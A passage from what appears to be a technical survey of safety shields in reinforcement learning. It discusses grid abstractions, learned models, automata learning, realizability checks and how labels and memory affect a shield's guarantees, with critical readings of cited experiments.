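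The third system was a cart that balances a pole. The pole's motion depends on its angle θ, its angular velocity ω and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position or speed, so the grid needs only θ and ω. The researchers knew of no useful constant quantity here. With 20 by 20 cells in the original coordinates, the algorithm discarded every cell. They therefore stopped it after three rounds, when the outline of the safe region was roughly visible, and fitted a cubic polynomial p(θ) through the middle of the region. Replacing ω with ω − p(θ) gave a working shield on a grid of the same size.

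| | Cells, original | Cells, transformed | Time, original | Time, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Balancing pole | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The speed-up for the ball is closer to a hundredfold than the thousandfold the paper reports. The paper's figure relies on the 19 minutes from the 2023 experiment, whose grid had 3.6 million cells. With 900,000 cells, the same method took just over two minutes. The researchers also chose the grid sizes by eye so that the shields looked similar, and neither shield in a pair allows strictly more than the other.

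In all three systems, the shielded agents that earned the most reward used the transformed shield. The theorem assumes exact transitions, but the experiments used sampling, so these shields also have only statistical support.

### When nobody knows the dynamics

Simulation requires a model of the system. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) learn one from recorded transitions. They use Gaussian process regression, which predicts the next state from similar recorded cases and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. In their version, called deep kernel learning, a neural network transforms the states before the method compares them. If the dynamics meet certain smoothness assumptions and the noise has a known limit, the prediction error stays within a computable bound with a chosen probability.

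The next step turns predictions into transition probabilities between cells. Suppose there is one dimension and no noise, and the model predicts that an action takes a cell to the range from 3.1 to 3.8, with an error of at most 0.05. The system then certainly arrives in the cell from 3 to 4. If the error could be 0.3, the system might also arrive in the cell below or above, so the only available bounds on each of the three probabilities are 0 and 1. The full calculation also accounts for noise and for the chance that the error bound fails. The result is an interval MDP, a robust MDP in which every transition probability has a lower and an upper limit.

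The shield algorithm combines this model with the specification automaton. It calculates the highest probability of a violation that any permitted policy could have under the worst-case probabilities in the intervals. It removes actions whose violation probability reaches the limit p and repeats the calculation until nothing changes. If every action in a state reaches the limit, it keeps the least risky one and marks the state as not guaranteed. From all other states, the real system's probability of a violation is also below p. This theorem covers policies that choose the same action everywhere in a cell.

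Reed and Lahijanian call the set of permitted policies maximal, but the impossibility result by Heck and colleagues shows that it cannot always contain every acceptable policy. The algorithm removes an action that is too dangerous in one state, even if the agent rarely reaches that state and its total risk would be acceptable.

In a test with two variables and p = 0.05, building the abstract model took about 16 minutes and computing the shield took less than a second. No violation occurred in 1,000-step runs from a million random starting states. The larger test used a simulated satellite with six variables and 35 modes of operation. Its abstract model had 51,450 states and took 17 hours to build.

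The satellite's specification required safety only for the next two one-minute steps. The shield could guarantee this in 59.6 percent of the abstract states. All 1,000 simulated satellites with a shield survived ten orbits under a random policy, while all those without one failed early. But when the researchers required safety for all time, the algorithm found no safe action anywhere. They suspect the choice of variables caused this, because the labels included how fast the reaction wheels spun but not in which direction.

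*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) also builds interval MDPs, but requires the user to supply only noisy observations and an upper bound on the system's Lipschitz constant, which limits how far apart two nearby states can move in one step.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. The method estimates the probability of staying in a set for N steps at grid points with spacing δ. To cover the states between grid points, it subtracts dLδ at every step, where L limits how fast the features change. With d = 10, L = 1 and N = 10, keeping the total subtracted to 0.05 requires a spacing of at most 0.0005, even with unlimited data.

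Hashimoto and colleagues' method also needs two datasets, one to find a candidate safe set and another to certify it. The search may otherwise settle on a set that looks safe only because of chance patterns in the data.

### Shields that always leave a safe action

A moving robot cannot always stop and wait, so it is a problem if its shield has no safe action to choose. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) check in advance that the shield will always have one. They write the safety rules directly over real numbers in an extension of LTL. A solver then tests whether the rules are *realizable*, meaning that for every observation and every state of the shield's memory, at least one action satisfies all the rules.

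They tested this on a robot that navigates with a lidar, which measures distances in a fixed set of directions. Some rules prevent collisions, for example by forbidding a right turn if an obstacle is too close. With only these rules, the robot often moved back and forth, so another rule stops it from repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps. If that number is large and the rule distinguishes few actions, the robot can run out of permitted actions. With a memory of 100 steps and the action space divided into 30 cells, the robot never ran out in 500 test episodes, but the solver found that it was possible.

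Because the shield works with real numbers, it can replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. When a robot had no lidar data but its shield still did, the collision rules raised the success rate from 22 to 40 percent. Adding the rule against repetition raised it to 47 percent, and choosing the closest safe turn raised it to 69 percent. The collision rate fell from 78 percent to zero with the collision rules alone, and to about 1 percent in the other two versions. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to the lidar's limited view. Realizability guarantees that an action satisfying the rules exists, but the rules cover only what the sensor measures.

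The solver relies on another way of turning numbers into finitely many labels, which groups values by the comparisons in the specification instead of by a grid. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, give an example in which the environment chooses an integer x and the shield chooses an integer y. If x is below 2, y must be greater than 1 at the next step. If x is at least 2, y must be less than x. The labels x < 2, x = 2 and x > 2 are enough for this specification.

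The rules are unrealizable because if the environment chooses 1 and then 2, y must be strictly between 1 and 2, and no such integer exists. The method automatically finds short sequences like this, which show the designer which rules conflict.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use a backup controller instead of a grid. The designer must supply this controller and a safe region that the system never leaves while the controller is active. At each step, the shield uses a learned model to predict what would happen if the agent's action were followed by the backup controller. If the predicted probability of returning safely to the region within N steps is high enough, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over, so there is always an action to carry out.

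For the cart, the backup controller would brake, and the region would contain all stationary carts. At 1.5 metres and 1.2 m/s, a cart that coasts once and then brakes stops 0.1 metres from the wall. With an accurate model, this shield would therefore allow coasting there, whereas the grid allows it at that speed only at 3 metres or more. But the shield has to make a new prediction at every step at runtime. The permitted failure probabilities also add up, so to keep the total below 0.05 over 1,000 steps, the theorem by Goodall and Belardinelli requires an average of at most 0.00005 per step.

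## Can the abstract model be learned from labelled traces?

Reed and Lahijanian learned a system's dynamics from data but fixed the abstract states in advance with a grid. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learned the abstract states as well. The designer supplies only a safety specification and an observation function Z, which labels each state with the facts that matter for safety. Their method learns everything else from the agent's experience, including its accidents.

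The method alternates between training and model building:

1. The agent trains for a number of episodes under the current shield, and the program records a trace of each episode.
2. The program takes all traces collected so far, deletes the rewards and replaces each state with its label.
3. An algorithm called IoAlergia turns the labelled traces into an MDP.
4. A model checker computes a new shield from this MDP, and training continues.

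The first shield allows every action, because there is no data yet.

### From a tree of traces to a model

A labelled trace has the form Z(s₀), a₁, Z(s₁), a₂, Z(s₂), and so on. IoAlergia first arranges all traces in a tree. Traces that begin with the same labels and actions share a branch until they diverge, and each edge carries the number of traces that pass along it. Dividing these counts gives probabilities, so the tree is already an MDP. But it has no loops and describes only what happened in the recorded episodes.

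The algorithm then merges nodes with similar futures. To compare two nodes, it checks how often each action led to each label after them, and repeats the comparison further down their branches. If the statistical tests find no significant difference, it merges the nodes and adds their counts. A node that matches no existing state becomes a new state of the model.

Merging nodes lets an agent apply what it learns at one tile to similar tiles, so it need not fall into a pit from each of them to learn the risk. However, scarce data can make different nodes look alike. Suppose an action leads into a pit with probability 0.1 at one node and never at another. After five tries at each, there is a 59 percent chance that the agent has not fallen at either. The data then don't distinguish the nodes, and the merged state has an estimated risk of zero. The learned model converges to the true one only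 as the amount of data grows without limit, and there is no guarantee for any finite amount.

### Two tiles with one label

Tappler and colleagues tested their method in gridworlds with pits and slippery tiles. The agent knows its coordinates, but the label gives only the terrain of the agent's tile, as a letter, and which of the four neighbouring tiles are pits.

In the smallest "zigzag" map, two slippery tiles lie side by side above a pair of pits. Both have terrain *a* and a pit below, so they have the same label. If the agent moves right from the left tile and doesn't slip, it reaches the other slippery tile and the label stays the same. If it moves right from the right tile, it reaches firm ground with terrain *c* and no pit nearby. With enough traces, IoAlergia detects this difference and learns two states with the same label.

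At runtime, the history shows which of the two tiles the agent is on, even though the current label doesn't. An agent that comes from the firm ground on the left must be on the left-hand tile. The learned model thus adds memory to a coarse observation function. It can only recover distinctions that past labels and actions reveal, so more data won't help it tell apart two situations that always produce the same labels.

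### Why the label must determine the next learned state

To use this memory, the program tracks the current learned state by running the learned model in parallel with the environment. Both start in their initial states. After each action, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the learned model moves to the successor whose label is Z(s′). The shield then looks up the allowed actions for that learned state.

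This works only if there is never more than one such successor. The learned model must therefore be *deterministic given the labels*, meaning that if an action can lead from one learned state to two others, those two must have different labels. The next state is still random, but its label identifies it among the possible successors. The tree has this property from the start, because traces with the same labels and actions share a branch.

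The real environment may not have it. Suppose the labels for the robot on the slippery floor show only which neighbouring cells are pits. From (1, 4), a move east takes the robot to (2, 4) with probability 0.9 and to (3, 4) with probability 0.1. Neither cell is next to a pit, so both have the same label, and the learned model needs a single state for both. If the robot goes east again, it reaches (4, 4), directly north of a pit, with probability 0.1 from the first cell and 0.9 from the second. From the learned state, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

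A learned state can therefore represent a probability distribution over several concrete states, and different histories can produce many such distributions. Tappler and colleagues give this as the main reason some of their learned models had more states than the map had tiles.

There may also be no successor with the observed label. During training, the model represents an untried action as leaving the learned state unchanged. When the agent tries the action, it usually reaches a tile with a different label, one that none of the model's successors has. The published pseudocode has no rule for this case.

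A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023), addresses the problem by having the program keep a belief over up to four learned states instead of a single one. After each action, the program considers all successors of those states and gives more weight to those whose labels are closer to the observed state.

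That method also replaces hand-written labels with clusters of similar states, which IoAlergia splits further if their futures differ. For a car that has to climb a hill, 256 clusters became 363 learned states. Human knowledge still helped in a simulated moon landing, where policies computed from the learned model landed successfully 81 percent of the time when the researchers chose the clustering features by hand, and 35 percent when a statistical method chose them. The paper uses its models for planning rather than shielding, and suggests runtime monitoring of unsafe behaviour as future work.

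### What the learned shields achieved

The experiments in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* used 24 gridworlds, with three layouts in eight sizes each. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost half a point per step, and lost 100 points if it fell into a pit, which ended the episode. The researchers repeated the training 30 times on each map. Each run had 30 iterations of 1,000 episodes, with a new shield after each iteration. The shield allowed an action if the probability of avoiding the pits over just the next two steps was at least 0.95 times that of the safest action, so it could permit a risk of up to 5 percent even where a riskless action existed.

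In the zigzag maps, the direct route to the goal crosses slippery tiles next to pits. The shield made almost no difference on the three smallest maps but helped on the larger ones. On the fourth, agents with a shield needed about 10,000 episodes to reach a positive average return, compared with 15,000 without one. On the two largest, agents without a shield still failed to reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes.

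The results with a shield also varied more between repetitions. On the largest zigzag map, the gap between the repetitions with the fewest and the most violations stayed wide until the end of training. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some learned models did not capture enough safety-relevant information, but they left investigating this to future work. An average over 30 repetitions can hide this problem, which matters because anyone who uses the method relies on a single learned model.

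In the "slippery shortcuts" maps, the shield hardly affected returns or violations at any size. The researchers think this is because the pits lie further from the best routes, so the agent easily learns to avoid them by itself.

On the "walls" maps, where walls and pits block the shortest paths, the shield again helped only from the fourth size upwards. On the largest map, all 30 agents with a shield reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while agents without one did not do so within 30,000. The results varied less than on the zigzag maps. Slippery tiles are further from the best route here, so the shield can work well even if the learned probabilities are inaccurate.

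On the three smallest walls maps, the learned model was slightly larger than the map itself. On the others it was smaller, and the shield helped more as the difference grew. Tappler and colleagues see this as a sign that the method could scale to larger environments. But the difference grew with map size, and larger maps are also harder for an agent without a shield, so the experiments can't show whether the shield helped more because the model was relatively smaller or because the map was harder.

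### Actions that the agent has never tried

A learned model contains only the actions that the agent has tried, but a shield must also allow or block the others. Tappler and colleagues handle these untried actions differently during and after training.

In the model used during training, every untried action leads back to the same learned state, as if it had no effect on safety. The shield therefore allows the agent to try such an action unless the state is already more dangerous than the alternatives. In the model used for the final shield, which stays in place after training, every untried action leads to an unsafe state. That shield blocks an untried action wherever the agent has a tested alternative that is safe enough.

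Neither choice guarantees safety while the agent learns. If untried actions count as harmless, the shield can't identify a dangerous action until the agent has come to harm, either in the same learned state or in one the algorithm has merged with it. The researchers acknowledge that the agent must experience some violations and that their method cannot enforce absolute safety.

If untried actions counted as unsafe from the start, the agent would barely explore. Once one action in a state had turned out well, the shield would block the other three, and the agent would never find out whether they were safe. The shield would still be unsound, because the learned model uses point estimates and would count an action as safe after it had turned out well only a few times.

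### Deterministic models and slower merging

Waga and colleagues also learn a model during training, using a method they call dynamic shielding. Their models contain no probabilities. Waga and colleagues assume that the shield can observe the environment's moves, such as the inflow and outflow at each step in the earlier water tank example, and that these moves and the agent's action together determine what happens next. To fit this assumption, they removed all other randomness from their test environments.

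They build the model with a variant of RPNI, an older algorithm that also merges the nodes of a tree of traces. (*Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) describes a common framework for RPNI and IoAlergia in the software library that Tappler and colleagues used.) The original RPNI merges two nodes unless the merge would contradict the data. Early in training there is little data, so it merges too much, and the resulting shield blocks many safe actions. The variant merges two nodes only if the same sufficiently long sequence of moves and outputs has followed both. The required length falls as episodes get longer, so merging usually becomes easier as the agent improves.

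Untried combinations of moves lead to a safe state that the game never leaves, much like the paradise state. The shield still blocks an action if any recorded environment response leads to a violation. At 98 litres, for example, it blocks opening the valve once the data show that 2 litres can flow in while none flows out, which would fill the tank. The shield allows the action if the data contain only steps in which 1 litre flowed in and 1 litre flowed out.

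Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is sound if the learned model covers everything the real system can do and predicts the correct outputs. The data guarantee this only in the limit, when the agent has explored all the actions that the shield allows and the episodes are long enough to reach every state.

Dynamic shielding led to the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven test environments. It reduced these episodes by about 77 percent in a car race but only 20 percent, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a gridworld with a second robot. The final controllers in that gridworld were also less safe than those trained without a shield, completing 73 percent of test episodes without a violation compared with 80 percent. The researchers suspect that merging made some useful actions look dangerous, so the agent never explored them.

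### Boxes around known accidents

Both methods need someone to choose the labels. In *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, Ji and Filieri (2023) derive them from the agent's accidents. Their algorithm divides the state space into boxes and labels each box safe or unsafe. The unsafe boxes must contain every unsafe state the agent has visited. They may also contain a limited share of the visited safe states, up to 5 percent in three of the four test environments and up to 15 percent in the other.

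The algorithm treats unexplored regions as safe. When an accident happens in a safe box, it splits the box. It also merges neighbouring boxes with the same label if, for every action, their probabilities of leading to the safe and unsafe regions differ by no more than a small tolerance. This merging rule approximates the condition that states with the same label must behave alike.

When a statistical test indicates that accidents are more frequent than a limit λ, the method pauses training and uses a model checker to search for *counterexamples*, small parts of the abstract model in which the probability of an accident exceeds λ. The agent then practises offline on recorded transitions from these parts and receives a penalty for each accident. This makes it less likely to repeat the dangerous actions when it returns to the real environment, but the method doesn't block any actions.

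| Environment | Concrete states | Abstract states | Required safety | Standard learning | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 3,200 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.339 | 0.443 |
| HybridGrid | infinite | 41 | 0.80 | 0.548 | 0.687 |
| MarsRover | infinite | 149 | 0.80 | 0.681 | 0.775 |

The last two columns give the safety rates during training. Ji and Filieri report an average improvement of 40.3 percent, but much of it comes from DiscreteGrid, where the rate almost doubled. None of the four rates reaches the required level. The rule about unsafe boxes covers only accidents that have already happened. The paper's convergence result limits how many safe states the boxes misclassify, but it doesn't limit how many undiscovered dangers they miss.

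Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, do obtain a guarantee from merged traces, but for a model of a robot's task rather than its environment. They learn the task from demonstrations and allow only merges that keep the learned automaton within a given safety specification. This works because the automaton describes what the robot should do, so the algorithm can leave out anything unsafe. A model of the environment, however, must include everything that can happen, and restricting merges cannot add events that are missing from the data.

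### Learning only the probabilities

The problem is easier if the designer knows which transitions are possible. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) assumes this and learns only the probabilities. Two of its three estimators produce intervals instead of point estimates.

A *robust* shield uses the worst probabilities in the intervals, and an *optimistic* shield uses the best. If the risk of an action lies between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it. For an action with no data, these choices resemble the unsafe and harmless defaults of Tappler and colleagues. Unlike those defaults, intervals also distinguish an action tried three times from one tried three thousand times.

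A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would make the shield less strict. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores. At each step, it has a 5 percent probability of picking a random action from the full set. When they restricted exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. Exploring without the shield helps the agent learn, but the shield then can't guarantee safety during training.

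In an environment where an aircraft must avoid another plane, robust shields, which are more cautious, did not lead to safer policies than optimistic ones. The agent first found an imperfect route, which looked relatively safe because the other states had wider intervals. The shield then kept it on that route, even though a safer one might have existed. Updating the shield more often also made the final policy less safe there. The policy was unsafe in 12.9 percent of episodes with a new shield every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0 percent with a new shield every 2,000.

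The experiments also show that a short horizon can be dangerous. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. With shields that covered up to 75 steps, the agent took the risky road and had an accident in 40.1 percent of episodes. With shields that covered 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and had no accidents.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, show how much data a guarantee would require when the probabilities are unknown. In one version of their method, the shield estimates them from counts and checks whether a backup policy could still keep the agent safe after the proposed action. The guarantee applies once the agent has tried every action in every state a number of times of the order of

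(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ),

where H is the number of steps within which danger must become visible, ε′ is the tolerated error in the risk and δ is the permitted chance that the estimates are wrong.

For the robot's 25 cells and four actions, with H = 10 and ε′ = δ = 0.05, this is about 7.6 million tries per action and cell, ignoring a constant factor. These tries include going east from (3, 3), which always ends in the pit. In the experiments, the method reached the required safety in almost all cases with far less data, but the researchers measured this over the last 100 training episodes, after the agent had done most of its learning. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid accidents during data collection by sampling from a simulator, which an agent in an unknown environment doesn't have.

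## Does the guarantee survive when the agent sees more than the shield?

The robot's shield reads one of 25 cells, while the agent reads a camera image with thousands of pixels. The shield still protects the agent, because its soundness proof covers every policy that picks only allowed actions, however the policy chooses among them.

If the shield tolerates some risk, an agent that sees more than the shield can get around the risk limit. In the example with heavy parcels, a shield that reads only the cell and averages over past visits underestimates the risk for a loaded robot. The agent can see from the camera whether the robot is carrying anything, so it could even learn to make the dangerous move only when loaded. It can't get around the limit in this way if states with the same label behave alike, or if the shield uses the worst case over those states.

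### When the shield itself needs a new input

So far, the shield has had its own input, separate from the agent's. But a designer may want to run an existing shield on a different input. For example, a real robot may have a camera but no sensor that reports its exact cell.

Let Z be the observation function for which the designer computed the shield, and let e(s) be the new representation of state s. The same shield works unchanged if some function h computes the old labels exactly from the new representation:

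Z(s) = h(e(s)) for every state s that can occur.

At each step, the program computes h(e(s)) and looks up the allowed actions as before. The shield receives the same labels, so it allows the same actions, and the original proof still applies.

Such a function exists if no two states have the same representation but different labels. If two states do, no processing of e(s) can tell them apart, and the shield could allow only actions that are safe in both.

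The condition holds in a driving task from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia et al., 2026). The agent reads its coordinates and whether it is school time. The safety rules use four sensors, one for each adjacent cell. During school time, pedestrians occupy cells on the shortest route. If they always stand in the same cells, the coordinates and the school-time flag determine all four sensor readings, so h is a look-up table. Without the flag, h would not exist, because the road ahead could be empty or have a pedestrian on it at the same coordinates.

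In the video game Breakout, an agent's features can be enough to play the game but not enough to tell whether it is following a rule. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on the position of its paddle and the position and direction of the ball, then added a rule that it must clear the columns of bricks from left to right. Two games can have the paddle and ball in the same place but different bricks left, so the agent's features can't determine which bricks remain. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore gave the rule its own input, which showed every brick. Their method, called a restraining bolt, rewards the agent for following the rule but doesn't block any actions.

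A short history sometimes provides enough information to compute a label when a single representation does not. For example, one frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. A program that also stores the previous frame can compute a label that includes the direction.

### Finding the labels in a picture

In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) shield an agent that sees images. An object detector finds the positions of the objects that matter for safety. The shield uses these positions to check each action the agent chooses, and replaces unsafe actions with random safe ones. The agent learns from the whole image, so it can find rewards that depend on objects the detector ignores. The researchers trained the detector on synthetic images made from only one picture of each object and one background.

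The detector is an approximate version of h. Hunt and colleagues assume that every position it reports is within a distance ε of the true one, and they add a safety margin to make up for the error. Take a vehicle that approaches a fixed obstacle at speed v and can brake with deceleration B. If the measured distance can be wrong by ε, the vehicle must brake while that distance is still more than

v²/(2B) + ε.

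At 10 m/s with a deceleration of 5 m/s², this is 10 metres plus the margin.

Hunt and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe throughout training if the error bound holds for every image, the model of the objects' motion is correct, the agent starts in a safe state and a safe action is always available. The proof doesn't cover a detector that occasionally misses an object, because a miss would violate the error bound. In four simulated environments, their agent never reached an unsafe state.

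### What the shield remembers and the agent doesn't

An agent that observes the present in detail can still lack information the shield has stored about the past. Suppose an agent observes only the level of the water tank, while a post-shield requires the valve to keep each position for at least three seconds. At 50 litres, the agent chooses to close the valve. If the valve has been open for at least three seconds, it closes and the level falls by up to 1 litre. If the valve opened one second ago, the shield keeps it open and the level rises by up to 2 litres.

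The same observation and the same choice therefore lead to different results, depending on what happened earlier. For this agent, the process is *non-Markovian*, meaning that the current observation and action leave out information that helps predict the next step. The agent can only learn an average over the two cases, and that average changes during training because it depends on how often the agent switches the valve.

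A pre-shield gives the agent part of the missing information. While the valve must stay open, the list of allowed actions contains only "open". But the list is the same one second and two seconds after the valve opens, so it doesn't show how much of the wait remains.

### Why learning still converges

Alshiekh and colleagues solve this problem by giving the agent the shield's state q in addition to the environment's state s. They treat each pair (s, q) as a single state of a larger MDP. With a pre-shield, this MDP contains only the allowed actions, and its transition probabilities are

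P′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ is the shield state that follows q after label f(s) and action a, and 0 otherwise.

The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so this is an ordinary MDP. Any learning algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on ordinary MDPs therefore converges here to the best policy that the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield.

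For a post-shield, the argument also needs a fixed rule for replacing unsafe actions. The replacement may be random, but its probabilities may depend only on s, q and the agent's proposed actions. Hunt and colleagues' random choice among the safe actions meets this requirement. In their 2025 survey, Könighofer and colleagues likewise require that the shield's restrictions and corrections do not change over time. A shield that is repeatedly recomputed from new data, such as one built from a learned automaton, meets this condition only once it stops changing.

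Alshiekh and colleagues also say post-shields have the advantage that the agent doesn't need to know about the shield. This is compatible with the convergence argument, because an agent without q is just as safe but may fail to find the best policy. With or without q, the shield has to stay on after training.

There is an exception for shields without memory. The agent doesn't need q if two conditions hold:

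- The specification only restricts the current label, so its automaton has a single state apart from the error state.
- The current label determines the state of the abstract model.

The allowed actions then depend only on the current label, and the agent can learn from s alone. The robot's shield for "never fall into a pit" meets both conditions. The tank's shield doesn't, because its specification automaton has six accepting states. It would meet both without the three-second rule.

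### How much of the shield's state does the agent need?

A shield's state can be large because it combines the states of two automata, but the agent may already observe part of it. For example, the tank's game has 600 combinations of level and valve history. An agent that reads the level is missing only the history, which has six possible values.

De Giacomo and colleagues make a more general claim for their restraining bolts. They give the agent the state of the specification automaton but none of the features used to evaluate the rule. In Breakout, the agent observes its progress through the columns but not which bricks remain. Their Theorem 6 states that this is enough to learn an optimal policy.

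The proof has a gap. Let ℓ stand for the features hidden from the agent. The proof assumes that

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a),

because the next automaton state q′ can be worked out from q and ℓ′ without ℓ. However, ℓ may also affect s′ and ℓ′. In Breakout, the ball bounces only where there is still a brick, so the hidden bricks influence the ball's next direction. The theorem holds if the hidden features affect the future only through s and q. In the experiments, the agents did learn to clear the columns in the right order, but De Giacomo and colleagues chose the training times so that this would happen, and they note that the policies were generally not optimal.

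The driving task by Ascari and colleagues has a similar gap in one of its two maps, where the car repeats its previous action with probability 0.3 instead of carrying out the new one. A car that has been driving towards a pedestrian may therefore fail to turn away, but neither the agent's observation nor the four sensors include the previous action.

Their method partly compensates for this by judging whole manoeuvres, such as driving north to the next intersection, instead of single steps. A neural network learns from the sensor-based rules how likely each manoeuvre is to end safely, given the agent's coordinates and the school-time flag. The agent then chooses risky manoeuvres less often. On the larger map, which has no repeated actions, a network trained in advance reduced violations to almost zero. A network trained alongside the agent reduced them by 87 percent compared with an agent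 that had the same manoeuvres but no shield. The method does not guarantee safety, because it only lowers the probability of choosing risky manoeuvres and relies on learned estimates to identify them.

Information about hidden parts of the state can also speed up learning. In experiments from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents given a state estimator's output learned faster than agents given only the raw observations.

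### A car and a submarine

The first shielding experiments gave the agent and the shield different inputs. In the driving experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent is a neural network that reads the four variables for the car's position and heading and chooses among eight headings. The shield reads only a label that warns of walls less than 60 pixels away. A program calculates this label from the same four variables, so the condition Z = h(e) holds exactly.

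Such a coarse label is enough because the car can turn quickly. Each step, it moves 3 pixels and can turn up to 7.5 degrees, for a turning radius of about 23 pixels. A car heading straight for a wall can therefore turn parallel to it well within 60 pixels. Computing the shield took two seconds.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that collects divers and has to surface for oxygen. The agent receives only colour images of the screen, while the shield receives the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of divers on board, read directly from the simulator's internal state. The shield enforces two rules: the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface without divers while it still has enough oxygen. The shielded agent never broke either rule and scored as well as the agent without a shield. The rules don't cover collisions with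 enemies or other objects, so the submarine could still be destroyed.

In both experiments, the network received no information about the shield's state, so the convergence argument would apply only if the shields had no memory. Even then, it would give little assurance about these agents, because learning with a neural network converges much less reliably than learning with a table of values, as *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) points out.

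Giacobbe and Kroening also gave the shield the complete state of the game. An Atari game's state consists of 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers, which together determine the screen image. Before each move, the shield uses the emulator to check every possible continuation for a few steps ahead. It then takes the agent's highest-rated action among those whose continuations are all safe.

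The researchers wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games and tested agents trained with five well-known algorithms. All the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only four held for every agent. Looking three steps ahead was enough to prevent violations of all the properties the researchers considered simple, such as not overheating the gun in the game Assault. It doesn't help in Bowling, where a ball that misses every pin may have left the player's hand hundreds of frames earlier. The method needs no abstract model, but it needs an exact copy of the environment to simulate future steps.

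### A toolkit that writes the model

In the 2026 toolkit from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the user connects the agent's observations to the shield with a translation function τ, a short Python function that takes an observation and returns a value for every variable in the shield's model. It plays the role of h, so it works only if the observation contains everything the model needs. τ can copy the agent's coordinates if the observation includes them, but if the model is coarser than the observation, τ has to round continuous values to the model's states.

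For gridworlds, the user doesn't even have to write τ. The toolkit extends MiniGrid, a popular collection of gridworlds for reinforcement learning, with slippery tiles and other moving characters. A single command translates a gridworld's definition into PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic models. The walls and dangerous tiles become named formulas, and each possible movement becomes a rule with its probabilities. The model matches the environment because both come from the same definition.

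The toolkit then calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training. If the risk of every action in a state exceeds the user's threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

Pranger and Könighofer tested this on two gridworlds, with five training runs for each setting. The first is the slippery gridworld with lava mentioned earlier, where shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 left few accidents. Pranger and Könighofer plot these as curves and don't give exact counts. Each slippery tile moved the agent north or south with probability 0.1. A move with a 0.1 chance of ending in lava exceeds both thresholds, so most of the remaining accidents probably began with a slip that carried the agent next to the lava.

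In the second gridworld, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, and the threshold was 0. As in the experiment with two drones, the model treats the opponent as an adversary. The shield therefore doesn't need to track which part of its patrol the opponent is on, which the agent's observation might not include. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the opponent, while the unshielded agent was caught repeatedly throughout training.

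The current version lists every state of the model individually, which limits it to small environments. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace this with a more compact representation.

### Where the labels come from

The car, the submarine and the toolkit's gridworlds have exact labels because a simulator provides them. Ascari and colleagues also assume that their four sensors make no errors. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) trains agents that see only the screen, but an expert-written function labels the game's true state.

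Hunt and colleagues criticised this reliance on simulators in 2020, since a real robot has to infer the state from imperfect sensors. Their own system is the exception because it uses a detector, and its guarantee depends on the detector's error bound. Könighofer and colleagues likewise write in their survey that a shield can ensure that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but not that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

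## What can a shield guarantee when its labels hide part of the state?

A label can be correct and still leave out information that matters for safety. Suppose the robot on the slippery floor has lost its position sensor and can sense only which sides of its cell have a wall and whether it has fallen into a pit. Eight safe cells have no adjacent wall, so they share the label "no wall". Going east from (3, 3) ends in the pit at (4, 3), and so does going south from (4, 4) or north from (4, 2). Only west is safe in all eight cells, so a shield that reads only the current label would have to send the robot west whenever it entered one of them.

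A shield with memory can allow more actions, because earlier moves and labels rule out many of the cells that match the current label.

### Following the set of possible positions

The shield keeps a set B of all states the robot could be in, which is the belief support. When the agent takes action a and the next label is z, the new support is

B′ = {s′ : f(s′) = z and P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B}.

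The new support contains every state that the robot could have reached from the old support and that matches the new label. The update depends on which transitions are possible, but not on how likely they are.

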